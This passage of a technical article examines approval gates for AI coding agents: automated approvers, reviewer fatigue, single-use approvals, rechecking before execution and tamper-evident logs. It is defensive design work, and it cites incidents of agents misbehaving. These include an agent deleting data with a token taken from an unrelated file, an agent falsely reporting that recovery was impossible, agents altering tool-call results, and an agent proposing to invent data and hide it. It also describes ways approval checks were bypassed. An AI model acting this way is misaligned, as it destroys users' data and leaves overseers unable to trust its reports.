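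In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests. It allowed 81.0% of unsafe actions, but they do not consider this result comparable with the 17%.

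The classifier also has trouble with damage that isn't apparent from the conversation or the command, as in Caper's hidden-damage tests. In those tests, however, Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, rather than Anthropic's own model.

Auto mode would probably have blocked the deletion of `shop-data`. Its default rules bar the agent from deleting a resource that holds data unless the agent created it in that session or the user named it. The same rule would have blocked the deletion of `build-cache-old`, which was safe to delete, until the engineer named it.

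But if the engineer had made the same mistake as the agent and typed "delete the volume `shop-data`", that could have cleared the block. The classifier wouldn't have had information about the nightly writes that gave the reviewers a reason to refuse. Claude Code already gives the classifier information about a project's unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and developers can attach trusted notes to a tool call's result. An approval gate could give an automated approver facts from its snapshot in the same way.

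### Results from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and some run in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all of them for review, and they came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately rated how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

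The comparison is useful because it involves real work, but it isn't an experiment. Users may choose different modes for different tasks, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto mode sessions for different reasons. Some harmful actions in the manual group may also have run under a broad "allow" rule without anyone seeing a prompt. Part of the gap would then come from auto mode setting such rules aside, not from better judgement. The 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

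Another advantage of automated approvers is that developers can attack them repeatedly and fix the weaknesses they find. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. The share of attacks the classifier missed, including ones Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

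In a separate test, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without an approver, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) says he would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch a harmless-sounding package that steals data.

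### Dividing the work between people and software

OpenAI and Anthropic both want automated approvers to replace most human approval prompts. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review handled the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer method in four of the seven and stopped to ask the user in three, so a person answered three requests instead of 720.

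Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. They also found ways to mislead it, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. The case for using it on routine commands is still strong, because the realistic alternative is often a person who has stopped reading the prompts or has turned them off.

Rare, high-stakes actions are an exception. In the announcement that reports the 13.6%, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It wrote in an earlier article that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. A company can enforce this review in Claude Code with a rule that requires a prompt for particular commands, even in auto mode.

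The advice depends on reviewers doing much better when requests are few and important. The high rejection rate for plans gives some reason to think so. The research on rare targets gives reason for doubt, since a reviewer who sees only a few requests may still go months without seeing a bad one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. The simulation's reviewer fatigue was assumed, but the conclusion is sensible, because removing 95% of prompts achieves little if the prompt for the production deletion is one of those removed.

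A system can also require both a person and software to approve an action before it runs. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 14% overall, so the commands that the software missed were also harder for people to catch.

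A careful reviewer with a good snapshot could add much more. Suppose 0.5% of proposed deletions are wrong, software catches 89% of those, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest. About 2% of the errors would then get past both. At the earlier illustrative cost of about $25 per review, adding the reviewer is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $57,000. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the errors the software misses, that threshold rises to about $900,000.

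For deleting production data, working in series is the best of these arrangements, provided the software can only veto. The software shouldn't count as one of the two people the shop's policy requires. The gate should also hide the software's verdict until the reviewers have decided, because reviewers who see "passed automated review" may look less closely.

The arrangement has a drawback for reviewers, since they see errors less often as the software removes more of them. In the example, the share of requests reaching a person that are wrong falls from one in 200 to about one in 1,800. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

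Willison instead wants to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Where that is possible, it is better than relying on a reviewer, because an agent without permission to delete a volume can't do so even if the reviewer misses the attempt.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting requests that it knows to be wrong. It can't calculate the rate from ordinary records, because they don't include the errors that everyone missed. Airports have long planted tests with threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

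In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 tests per person, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 tests per person, depending on the period.

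Few approval gates could test individuals that thoroughly. The airport inserted an image into 2.9% of bags. At the same rate, a reviewer who handles 20 requests a day would see 100 planted cases in about eight months. A team of ten such reviewers would see 100 in less than four weeks, so measuring the team makes more sense. If the team caught 80 of the 100, its true catch rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%.

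The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the projected images were more likely to catch these items. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. Planted cases are therefore better for comparing teams or tracking one team over time than for predicting how many real errors will get through.

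One reason is that some planted cases are too easy. In earlier research at an airport, screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. People also learn to recognise cases they have seen before. As the airport's average score rose towards 90%, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when that happens.

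For the online shop, a good planted case would copy a real kind of mistake, such as a staging clean-up whose volume identifier belongs to production, or a deletion whose only backup is on the volume itself. A request to "delete everything in production" would be a poor test. The planted request should use an invented identifier, so that the provider would have nothing to delete even if the gate failed to block the test case. A careful reviewer who looks up the identifier will discover that the request is a test, and the shop should count that as a catch.

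Past requests can also serve as tests. Reid and colleagues suggest having people examine them with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, then comparing those answers with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. The cases are realistic, but they can't include errors that even a thorough examination misses.

Planting cases may not make reviewers much better at catching real errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and giving people feedback, but this also increased false alarms. According to its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A team that uses planted cases should also track how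 many correct requests its reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted case.

### Decision times and rejection rates

Very short decision times are a useful warning that the reviewer may not have read the whole snapshot. The snapshot for `shop-data` has 14 fields, and nobody can read it in five seconds. Long times are much less informative, because the reviewer may have been away.

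*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. It compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the researchers think that the code spent longer waiting and that people spent less time inspecting it.

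A gate should therefore record how long a request waits separately from how long the reviewer has it open. It can also record whether the reviewer opened any of the evidence, though opening a page doesn't prove the reviewer read it. Forcing reviewers to wait before they answer is unlikely to solve the problem, since slowing responses was one of the six remedies that didn't help people find rare targets.

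A falling rejection rate is just as ambiguous. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study may have become less careful, or the agents may have written better code, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The drop in comments suggests less scrutiny, but better code would also need fewer comments.

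The rejection rate also doesn't show which requests a person rejects. Two reviewers may each refuse three requests in 100, with one stopping three mistakes and the other blocking three correct deletions. Planting known errors among the requests can show which reviewer catches mistakes.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. Such a run justifies a closer look, but it isn't enough to blame the reviewer. If 0.5% of requests are wrong, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 61% chance of approving 100 in a row.

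## Tying the approval to the action and rechecking before execution

At 14:31 the on-call engineer approved the deletion of `build-cache-old`, using evidence that the gate had frozen at 14:24. The gate hasn't sent the request to the provider yet. It could still run a different action from the one the engineer approved, or the volume could have changed since 14:24.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12, the product ran an action that the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, a user approved a command on one machine and OpenClaw ran it on another. In the other five, something changed after the approval but the product still treated the approval as valid, as when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen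 of the 17 flaws concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are across products.

### A permission that works once

An approval should be a small record that permits one exact action, once, for a short time. The engineer's approval has five fields.

| Field | Value for `build-cache-old` | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | Digest of the request to delete `vol-50977` | Running a different action |
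| Snapshot digest | Digest of the evidence frozen at 14:24 | Attaching the approval to other evidence |
| Approver | The on-call engineer's login | Approval by the agent, or by someone without the authority |
| Expiry time | 14:39 | Acting on old evidence |
| One-time number | A long random number | Using the approval twice |

In UT Austin's lecture, approvals have much the same parts and expire 15 minutes after the person gives them. Here that rule would let the gate act until 14:46 on evidence from 14:24, so the shop counts the 15 minutes from the snapshot instead.

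The gate has to compare the action with its digest immediately before execution, because software can swap the action after the user approves it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a malicious web page that shows "pay Alice" until the user approves, then changes the recipient as the browser submits the form. The proposed defence records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request, and asks the user to approve again if they differ.

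In pseudocode, the gate runs an approved action like this:

```
run(action, snapshot, one_time_number):
    approval = find(one_time_number)

    in one indivisible step:
        require approval.state == "approved"
        require now < approval.expires_at
        approval.state = "used"

    require digest(action)   == approval.action_digest
    require digest(snapshot) == approval.snapshot_digest
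    require the approval is safely on record

    delete the target only if the snapshot's conditions still hold
```

If any `require` fails, the gate stops. The approval is then spent even though nothing ran, and another attempt needs a new one.

An approval can be in one of five states.

| State | How it gets there | What the gate may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The gate sends the snapshot to a reviewer | Wait |
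| Approved | The reviewer says yes | Make one attempt before the expiry time |
| Declined | The reviewer says no, or withdraws an approval before the gate uses it | Nothing |
| Expired | Time runs out, or someone stops the agent | Nothing |
| Used | The gate starts its one attempt | Nothing more |

The last three states are final. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal and not a standard, likewise makes an authorisation permanently unusable once someone has used or refused it.

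The gate must change an approval from "approved" to "used" in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the gate could both read "approved" before either writes "used", and both would run the action. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) prevents this by testing and marking the one-time number in a single operation, so only one request can succeed. The first of use, withdrawal or expiry takes effect, so if the engineer withdraws the approval after the gate has sent the deletion, that does not stop it.

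A "declined" state is useful only if the software then blocks the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, that carried out the protected action after the person clicked "Reject".

Using an approval once also doesn't guarantee that the action happens once, as *PACE* (2026) points out. If the gate sends a deletion and the connection drops before the provider answers, the gate can't tell whether the deletion happened. Repeating "delete `vol-50977`" would do no further harm, but repeating "delete the oldest backup" would destroy a second backup. *PACE* records each call before sending it and retries only when it can prove that the call was never sent. Where the provider supports it, the gate can also attach a unique key to the request. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a provider that receives the same key and request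 again returns the stored result without repeating the action.

### Why silence is not consent

A pending request may go unanswered because the reviewer is asleep or busy, or because the notification never arrived. If the gate treated silence as approval, dangerous actions would run when nobody was watching, and an attacker could get them through by submitting them at 3 a.m. UT Austin's lecture warns against ever treating an operator's unavailability as implied permission.

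Treating silence as a denial is safer, but it can mislead the agent. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, compares three ways to handle an unanswered request: deny it after a time limit, wait forever, or wait forever and send one reminder. Joshi objects that an automatic denial also answers for the person. An agent that receives "declined" may abandon a good plan as if somebody had judged it harmful. A separate "expired" state avoids this by showing that nobody decided. Joshi applies the same idea when a user stops the agent. The program withdraws its open requests, refuses any later "Allow", and tells the model that nobody refused.

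Joshi recalls the behaviour of five such programs from testing, four of which wait indefinitely. Nothing runs while they wait, but a reviewer who returns on Monday may approve a deletion based on Friday's evidence. The gate can avoid this by keeping the request open but letting its evidence expire, then gathering a new snapshot when the reviewer opens the request. The waiting request must also survive a restart, so *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) keeps it in permanent storage until a person answers.

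The best expiry time depends on how quickly the facts change and how long a careful review takes. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable choice for a storage volume, but no experiment supports that number. An expiry time only limits how old the evidence can be. A server can start writing to a volume one second after the approval, so the gate still needs to recheck the volume before execution, however short the limit is.

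### A screen that could approve what it never displayed

TYPO3 is an open-source system for managing websites, and its nr-llm extension lets AI agents use tools in it. When an agent proposes tool calls that need approval, the extension pauses the run until a person decides. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a record of a design decision, describes two flaws in the code that resumed paused runs.

The extension's approval inbox sent back a digest of the calls it had shown the reviewer, and the software compared it with the calls waiting for approval. A second screen, the Tool Playground, sent only the run's identifier and a yes or no, so a reviewer could use it to approve calls it had never displayed.

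Even the inbox made its comparison too early, before the software claimed the run (reserved it so that only one process could resume it). Suppose two reviewers open the same harmless request. The first approves it, the calls run, and the agent continues until it pauses again, this time to delete something. The second reviewer's approval may have passed its comparison while the harmless request was still waiting. If the software then claims the run after the second pause, that approval lets the deletion run.

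With the fix, the reviewer's decision carries the digest from whichever screen displayed the request. The software now compares digests after it claims the run and loads the claimed calls, instead of before. It treats a missing digest as a mismatch. Both screens use this same comparison, so a new screen can't skip it by accident.

The second flaw was that if the software failed to save who had approved an action, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway, so a destructive call could run with no record of who approved it. The extension now blocks any write whose approval it can't record, and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as a write. After blocking a write, it returns the run to waiting so a person can review it again.

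TYPO3 makes two sensible exceptions to requiring a record. Calls that only read data continue without one because they change nothing. A denial also takes effect without one, because otherwise a storage failure would leave the dangerous request open for someone else to approve after a reviewer had tried to reject it.

The digest covers only the waiting tool calls. The conversation and its counters change every round, so including them would invalidate every approval. The digest can therefore show that the reviewer saw these calls, but not that the data they will change is still the same.

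### Frozen evidence and a moving world

The snapshot of `build-cache-old` will always give 8 October as the date of the last write, even if the volume receives new files after the snapshot is taken. Such a change between snapshot and execution is called drift, and freezing more of the request doesn't prevent it. *Agent-First Tool API*, for example, stores the complete call and restores it after approval so that its parameters can't change, but the system may still change so that the call no longer makes sense when it runs.

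Santos-Grueiro found that two widely used tools, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, don't reread the approval or the outside state when an approved call runs. In one LangChain experiment, the approval or the data changed while calls were waiting, and all 28 affected writes went through without valid authority. In matching runs, added software rechecked the evidence just before the tool ran and blocked all 28.

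Asking the agent to recheck is not enough. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each of 36 runs, a service withdrew the approval or altered a relevant fact.

| Information available to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol: unauthorised completions | Claude Sonnet 5.5: unauthorised completions |
|---|---|---|
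| No signal | 25 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| A tool for checking the status | 2 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| A notice of the change | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The agents' ordinary tools couldn't have revealed some of these changes, so the first row is partly unfair to the agents. Still, the two models used the same status tool very differently. A notice helps only if it arrives before the agent acts, and a change can always happen after the agent's last check.

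### Three ways to recheck

A recheck needs a rule for which changes should stop the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three rules in a system called ShiftGuard:

- **Any change anywhere.** The system keeps one counter that rises with every change, and blocks the action if the counter has moved.
- **Any change to the item read.** Each item has its own version number, and the system blocks the action if that number has moved.
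- **Any change that breaks a stated safety condition.** The system tests a list of facts that must be true, and ignores all other changes.

One of the 16 operations in the study deletes a stored file that nothing uses. It requires that the file's record shows no references to it, policy allows the deletion, the file is intact and nobody has already deleted it. If another program writes a log message elsewhere, only the first rule blocks the deletion. If someone adds an audit note to the file's record, the first two rules block it. If someone changes the policy to forbid the deletion, all three rules block it.

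The researchers ran the operations on a real database and made another program change the data just before each write. They tested each rule on 3,520 decisions, including 1,600 with a harmless change. They also tried five hazards that the stated conditions didn't mention.

| What blocks the action | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes under the stated conditions | Undeclared hazards missed |
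|---|---|---|---|
| Any change anywhere | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Any change to the item read | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Any broken condition | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The second rule's 80% depends on the test's design, because 80% of the harmless changes touched the item and the rule blocked exactly those. The zeros in the third column were also almost guaranteed, because the facts each rule had to protect were the same facts that defined an unsafe write.

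The results for the five undeclared hazards are more informative. One hazard was a new reference to the file, which appeared in a separate table while the file's own record still showed none. Another was an expired approval. The condition check let all five through in every trial because it had not been set up to check for them. The two broader rules caught the three hazards that changed the item's own record, but missed the new reference and a used-up quota. Those two were in tables that neither the version number nor the supposedly global counter covered, so a rule meant to catch "any change anywhere" catches only the changes its counter is set up to track.

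### Why the version number must come from the system

When an agent reads an item, the system can record the item's version itself or rely on the agent to state it in its proposal. Zheng and colleagues found that 4.9% of replayed decisions ended in an unsafe write when the system relied on the agent's number, and none did when it used its own record.

A single miscopied version number can cause the failure. Suppose an agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. Someone then forbids the deletion, which moves the item to version 18. The check compares 18 with 18 and lets the deletion through. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in unsafe writes. For models that copied the number accurately, at most 1.1% of decisions did.

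All the models in this test were small, and the best current models would probably copy the version number more reliably. But an agent that can choose the version number can also choose one that passes the check, either by mistake or because it followed hostile instructions in text it read. The gate already reads the volume's record for the snapshot, so it can store the version number itself without an extra read.

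### Any change, or only the changes that matter

UT Austin's lecture takes the strict position that drift invalidates the reviewer's decision, and that the system should prepare a new request and never extend the old approval to cover the new state. The argument is that the reviewer judged the action in one particular state. If that state has changed, nobody has approved the action in the new one, and software shouldn't guess what the reviewer would have said.

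In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that a change should trigger an inspection rather than automatically discard the decision. In their example, an agent with a £100 limit proposes an £80 refund and then waits for approval.

| Change during the wait | Strict rule | Lyu and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Ask again | Update the name and go ahead |
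| The limit falls to £90 | Ask again | Go ahead |
| A correction shows that the product had no defect | Ask again | Send the agent back to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Ask again | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Ask again | Block |

Their system gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, while a strict version check discarded all 84,000 decisions that were still sound. The runs repeat only 15 distinct cases, and the developers who wrote the conditions also defined the right answers. The results therefore show that the method can apply a good list of conditions, but not that people will write one. When the researchers randomly removed the link between a decision and its critical fact in 10% of cases, the system let through 9.97% of the unsafe actions.

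The strict rule can block actions that are still safe. In one of Zheng and colleagues' timed tests, 16 other programs kept changing the data, and 70% of their changes were harmless. Agents safely completed 77.8% of actions under the condition check, 33.5% under the version check and 3.5% under the global counter. Each needless block also sends a reviewer another request, and reviewers who repeatedly see the same deletion because a label was edited may stop reading it. Approved deletions can also trigger the strict rule. If a reviewer approves deleting 30 temporary volumes together, the first deletion changes the account, and a rule against any change anywhere would void the approval for the other 29.

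For destructive actions, though, it is better on balance to be strict about changes to the item itself. Strictness causes extra reviews mainly for items that change all the time, and something that is safe to delete has usually been unchanged for a while. A change to a supposedly abandoned volume in the few minutes after approval is a good reason to look again. Under the earlier expected-loss rule, with a possible loss of $200,000, another review is worthwhile if more than about one in 6,400 such changes hides a danger that nobody listed.

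The gate should add stated conditions for facts outside the item, such as scheduled jobs that depend on it, because the item's version number doesn't cover those. It should also test the action against current policy. In *Faramesh*, the system treats a person's approval as one more fact and then evaluates the action again under the current policy and state. This would stop the kind of failure Santos-Grueiro found in OpenClaw, where an approved action waited in a queue and still ran after the owner had tightened the policy. For frequent, easily reversed changes, stated conditions alone are better.

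When a recheck blocks an action, the gate should give the agent the exact reason. Zheng and colleagues compared four messages for blocking small models in situations where no retry was safe.

| Message to the agent | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
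| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

### Checking and acting in one step

Even a good recheck can fail if something changes between the check and the action. Suppose the gate reads the volume's last write time at 14:33:01, finds nothing new, and sends the deletion at 14:33:02. Any files written in that second are deleted with the volume. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found gaps of this kind in the correct solutions to 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks. By joining two tool calls into one, they cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, which makes an accident less likely but still possible.

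Zheng and colleagues found that when they forced a change between the check and a separate write, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe writes, the same rate as with no check. When they left the timing to chance, the rate never exceeded 0.2%. A company with few changes might never notice the problem, but an attacker who can choose the timing would be closer to the forced case.

To keep the volume from changing between the check and the deletion, the provider can check its version and delete it in one operation. For example, the gate sends "delete `vol-50977` only if it is still at version 41". *AID-Guard* requires the provider to do this whenever an approval depends on data that can change. If a provider doesn't offer conditional deletion, the gate can block new connections and writes to the volume, recheck it, and then delete it.

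Facts stored elsewhere are harder to include. Zheng and colleagues tried to fix the deletion that had missed a new reference to the file by making the delete command search for references. This caught existing references but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding one at that moment. The fix worked only when both programs had to take the same lock, a marker that lets one proceed while the other waits. With the lock, none of the 100 deletions was unsafe, and a typical deletion took 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10.

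A limit shared by several actions also needs to be checked and updated together with each action. In a test from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), 256 money transfers drew on a budget with room for 50. When the system checked the budget separately from each transfer, about 80 went through, because many transfers read the same remaining balance. When it checked and updated the budget together with the transfer, exactly 50 did. Agents could exceed a cap on record deletions in the same way if the system checked the cap separately from each deletion.

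No single step can cover both the shop's approval system and the provider's storage, since they belong to different companies. When Lyu and colleagues changed a refund policy just after the check in a test, a condition on the order alone let all 100 invalid refunds through, because the order hadn't changed. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a very short-lived permission for one exact action. The approval system issues it, and the system that holds the data uses it up in the same step as the write. If the approval is withdrawn, the action can still go ahead only until the reservation expires. On two cloud machines, 96.75% of attempts on separate items finished within a 100-millisecond window.

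*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the checks, the use of the approval and the action to take effect at a single point. Few storage providers will offer that to an outside gate. The shop can come close by marking the approval as used immediately before it sends a conditional request.

### New writes to `build-cache-old`

At 14:32, a minute after the engineer's approval, a staging build starts and writes two gigabytes of files to `build-cache-old`. The gate picks up the approved deletion at 14:33.

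Under the strict rule, the new files void the approval, but the gate has to detect them first. The shop's provider raises a volume's version number when someone edits its settings, but not when a server writes to it. Checking the version number alone would miss the new files, so the gate also compares the time of the last write with the snapshot.

Under the rule that only relevant changes count, the result depends on which conditions the shop wrote down.

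| Condition | After the build's writes |
|---|---|
| The volume belongs to staging | Still true |
| No production server has ever used it | Still true |
| The build job can recreate its contents | Still true |
| Nothing has written to it since the snapshot | Broken |

With only the first three conditions, the gate would delete the volume in the middle of a build, and the build job would need about 40 minutes to recreate the files. The gate could also cause a much worse loss. The orders team is looking for somewhere to keep a backup of `shop-data`. If a team member had used a staging server to copy last year's orders to this quiet volume, the first two conditions would still be true. The third would be false, but the gate can't test it, so it would delete the only backup.

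The fourth condition stops the deletion in both cases, so the list should include it for every volume. With that condition included, the two rules give different results only for changes such as an edited description. The shop ignores those changes but asks for approval again after any new write, new connection, or change of owner or environment.

The gate therefore marks the approval as used, deletes nothing, and reports to the agent that a staging build wrote to the volume at 14:32. The on-call engineer finds that an old setting had sent the build to the wrong cache, corrects the setting, and waits for the build to finish. At 14:50 the gate freezes a new snapshot, and at 14:52 the engineer approves the deletion again. This time the gate blocks new connections to the volume, confirms that nothing has written to it since 14:50, and deletes it at 14:53.

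## The record kept after the decision

After deleting `build-cache-old` at 14:53, the gate finishes by storing a receipt. The snapshot shows what the reviewer knew before deciding. The receipt adds the decision and the reason for it, the result of the recheck, the request that ran, and its effects.

UT Austin's lecture groups a receipt's fields by when the system can fill them in. Before the action runs, the system can record the digests of the action and the snapshot, the predicted effects, and how to undo them. At execution, it adds the approver, the approval's one-time number, the rechecked conditions, and the tool and credential it used. Last, it adds the observed effects, the affected objects' identifiers, and any checks and notifications.

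The shop's receipts for the refused deletion and the one that replaced it could look like this:

| Field | `shop-data` | `build-cache-old` |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | Delete `vol-48213` and its backups | Delete `vol-50977` |
| Snapshot | Frozen at 14:02:07, digest `9d2e…` | Frozen at 14:50, digest `c771…` |
| Decision | Declined by the on-call engineer at 14:08 and the orders team at 14:11 | Approved by the on-call engineer at 14:52 |
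| Reason | "Production volume, written to every night, no known backup" | "Staging build files that the build job can recreate" |
| Recheck | Not reached | Passed at 14:53: no writes or new connections since 14:50, still in staging |
| What ran | Nothing | One deletion request, under one-time number `…4f0a` |
| Expected effects | Loss of 200 gigabytes of production data | 80 gigabytes freed |
| Observed effects | At 14:12 the provider still lists the volume | At 14:55 the provider no longer lists the volume, and storage use has fallen from 1,000 to 920 gigabytes |
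| Recovery | Not needed; the orders team is arranging a backup | The build job can recreate the files in about 40 minutes |

The observed effects should come from a fresh query to the affected system, because a provider's reply to a deletion request may mean only that it has accepted the request. The gate reads the volume list and storage use again with its own read-only credential, then compares them with the prediction. If storage use had fallen by 280 gigabytes instead of 80, somebody would need to find out what else had been deleted.

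The same check should follow a refusal, because the agent may have found another way to do the damage. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file to make its deletion, which a gate that recorded only its own decisions would have missed.

The agent's own report cannot replace the query. Replit's agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but the restore then worked. Agents have also tampered with evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face incident altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed. It also cites an OpenAI case in which an agent in training wrote a task summary that proposed inventing missing data and hiding this from the user.

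### How a hash chain works

Software can add entries to an append-only record but never change or remove them. A hash chain makes most violations of that rule detectable, because each entry contains the digest of the one before it.

Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, describes such a chain for agents' actions. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that publishes many internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 29 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The recording software works as follows:

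1. It describes the action in a new record, with the tool, a digest of the parameters, the decision, who or what made it, the outcome, and the record's position in the session.
2. It adds the digest of the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so it gets a digest computed from the session's identifier, which stops anyone from moving it to another session unnoticed.
3. It puts the record into the canonical form of RFC 8785 and computes its SHA-256 digest. The next record will contain this digest.
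4. It signs the canonical text with the operator's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce one.
5. At the end of the session it may add a checkpoint, a signed note of the number of records and the last digest.

The shop's session would produce three records (with shortened, made-up digests):

| Position | Action | Outcome | Previous digest | Own digest |
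|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delete `shop-data` | Denied | `5e10…` (from the session's identifier) | `a41f…` |
| 1 | Delete `build-cache-old`, 14:33 | Blocked | `a41f…` | `07bc…` |
| 2 | Delete `build-cache-old`, 14:53 | Executed | `07bc…` | `e932…` |

The first two records matter even though no action ran. Msebenzi requires software to record denied, blocked, failed and timed-out actions, because a chain that recorded only successful actions could not show that the gate had stopped anything.

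If an intruder changes "denied" to "executed" in record 0, the record's digest is no longer `a41f…` and doesn't match the one stored in record 1. Updating record 1 to match changes its own digest, which breaks the link to record 2, and every altered record needs a new signature. Deleting record 1 leaves record 2 with the digest of a record that no longer exists.

Deleting record 2 is harder to detect because it is the last record. A checkpoint with a count of three would reveal the loss, but checkpoints are optional, so the intruder could delete the checkpoint too and leave a shorter chain that passes every test. To prevent this, the shop can send the latest digest to a separate system after each record.

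A program that checks the chain returns one of three verdicts. "Valid" means the chain is intact under the key the program used. "Invalid" means the program found the key but the records failed a check against it, for example because a signature was wrong. "Unverifiable" means the program couldn't complete the checks, perhaps because a record was missing or the operator no longer published the key. Separating the last two helps an investigator, since a wrong signature suggests tampering, while a missing key may only be the result of careless record-keeping.

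### What a valid chain can and cannot prove

A valid chain proves that someone with the signing key committed to these records in this order, and that nobody without the key has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the records are true, just as a matching digest doesn't prove that a snapshot's contents are true.

Msebenzi lists further limits. The timestamps are the operator's own claims, and nothing in a record proves which model acted. An operator who controls every copy can also keep two valid chains with different histories for the same session. Publishing the latest digest in an outside log would expose a later switch from one chain to the other, but the log can't confirm that the recorded events happened.

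The most serious weakness for an approval gate is the missing link to the approval. The format has a field that should let a checker confirm that the approved and recorded requests are identical, but the existing software, from Msebenzi's company, either leaves it empty or fills it with a reference to the record itself. The shop's receipt therefore needs to include the approval's one-time number and the digests of the action and snapshot.

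If a record is lost, the log looks the same as if the action had never happened. Msebenzi requires software to report any failure to save a record, but lets the operator choose whether to halt. The shop's gate already blocks every deletion until the approval is on record. Storage can still fail after the deletion, when it is too late to stop. In that case the gate should alert someone and withhold the result from the agent, so that the agent doesn't build further steps on an unrecorded change.

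### Detecting actions that nobody approved

Records of consent can also show that an agent acted without consent. Hua and colleagues use them for verifiable agent insurance, in which the company operating an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules and sets money aside for each promise. If a user reports a violation and an independent verifier confirms it from the records, the user receives a fixed payment.

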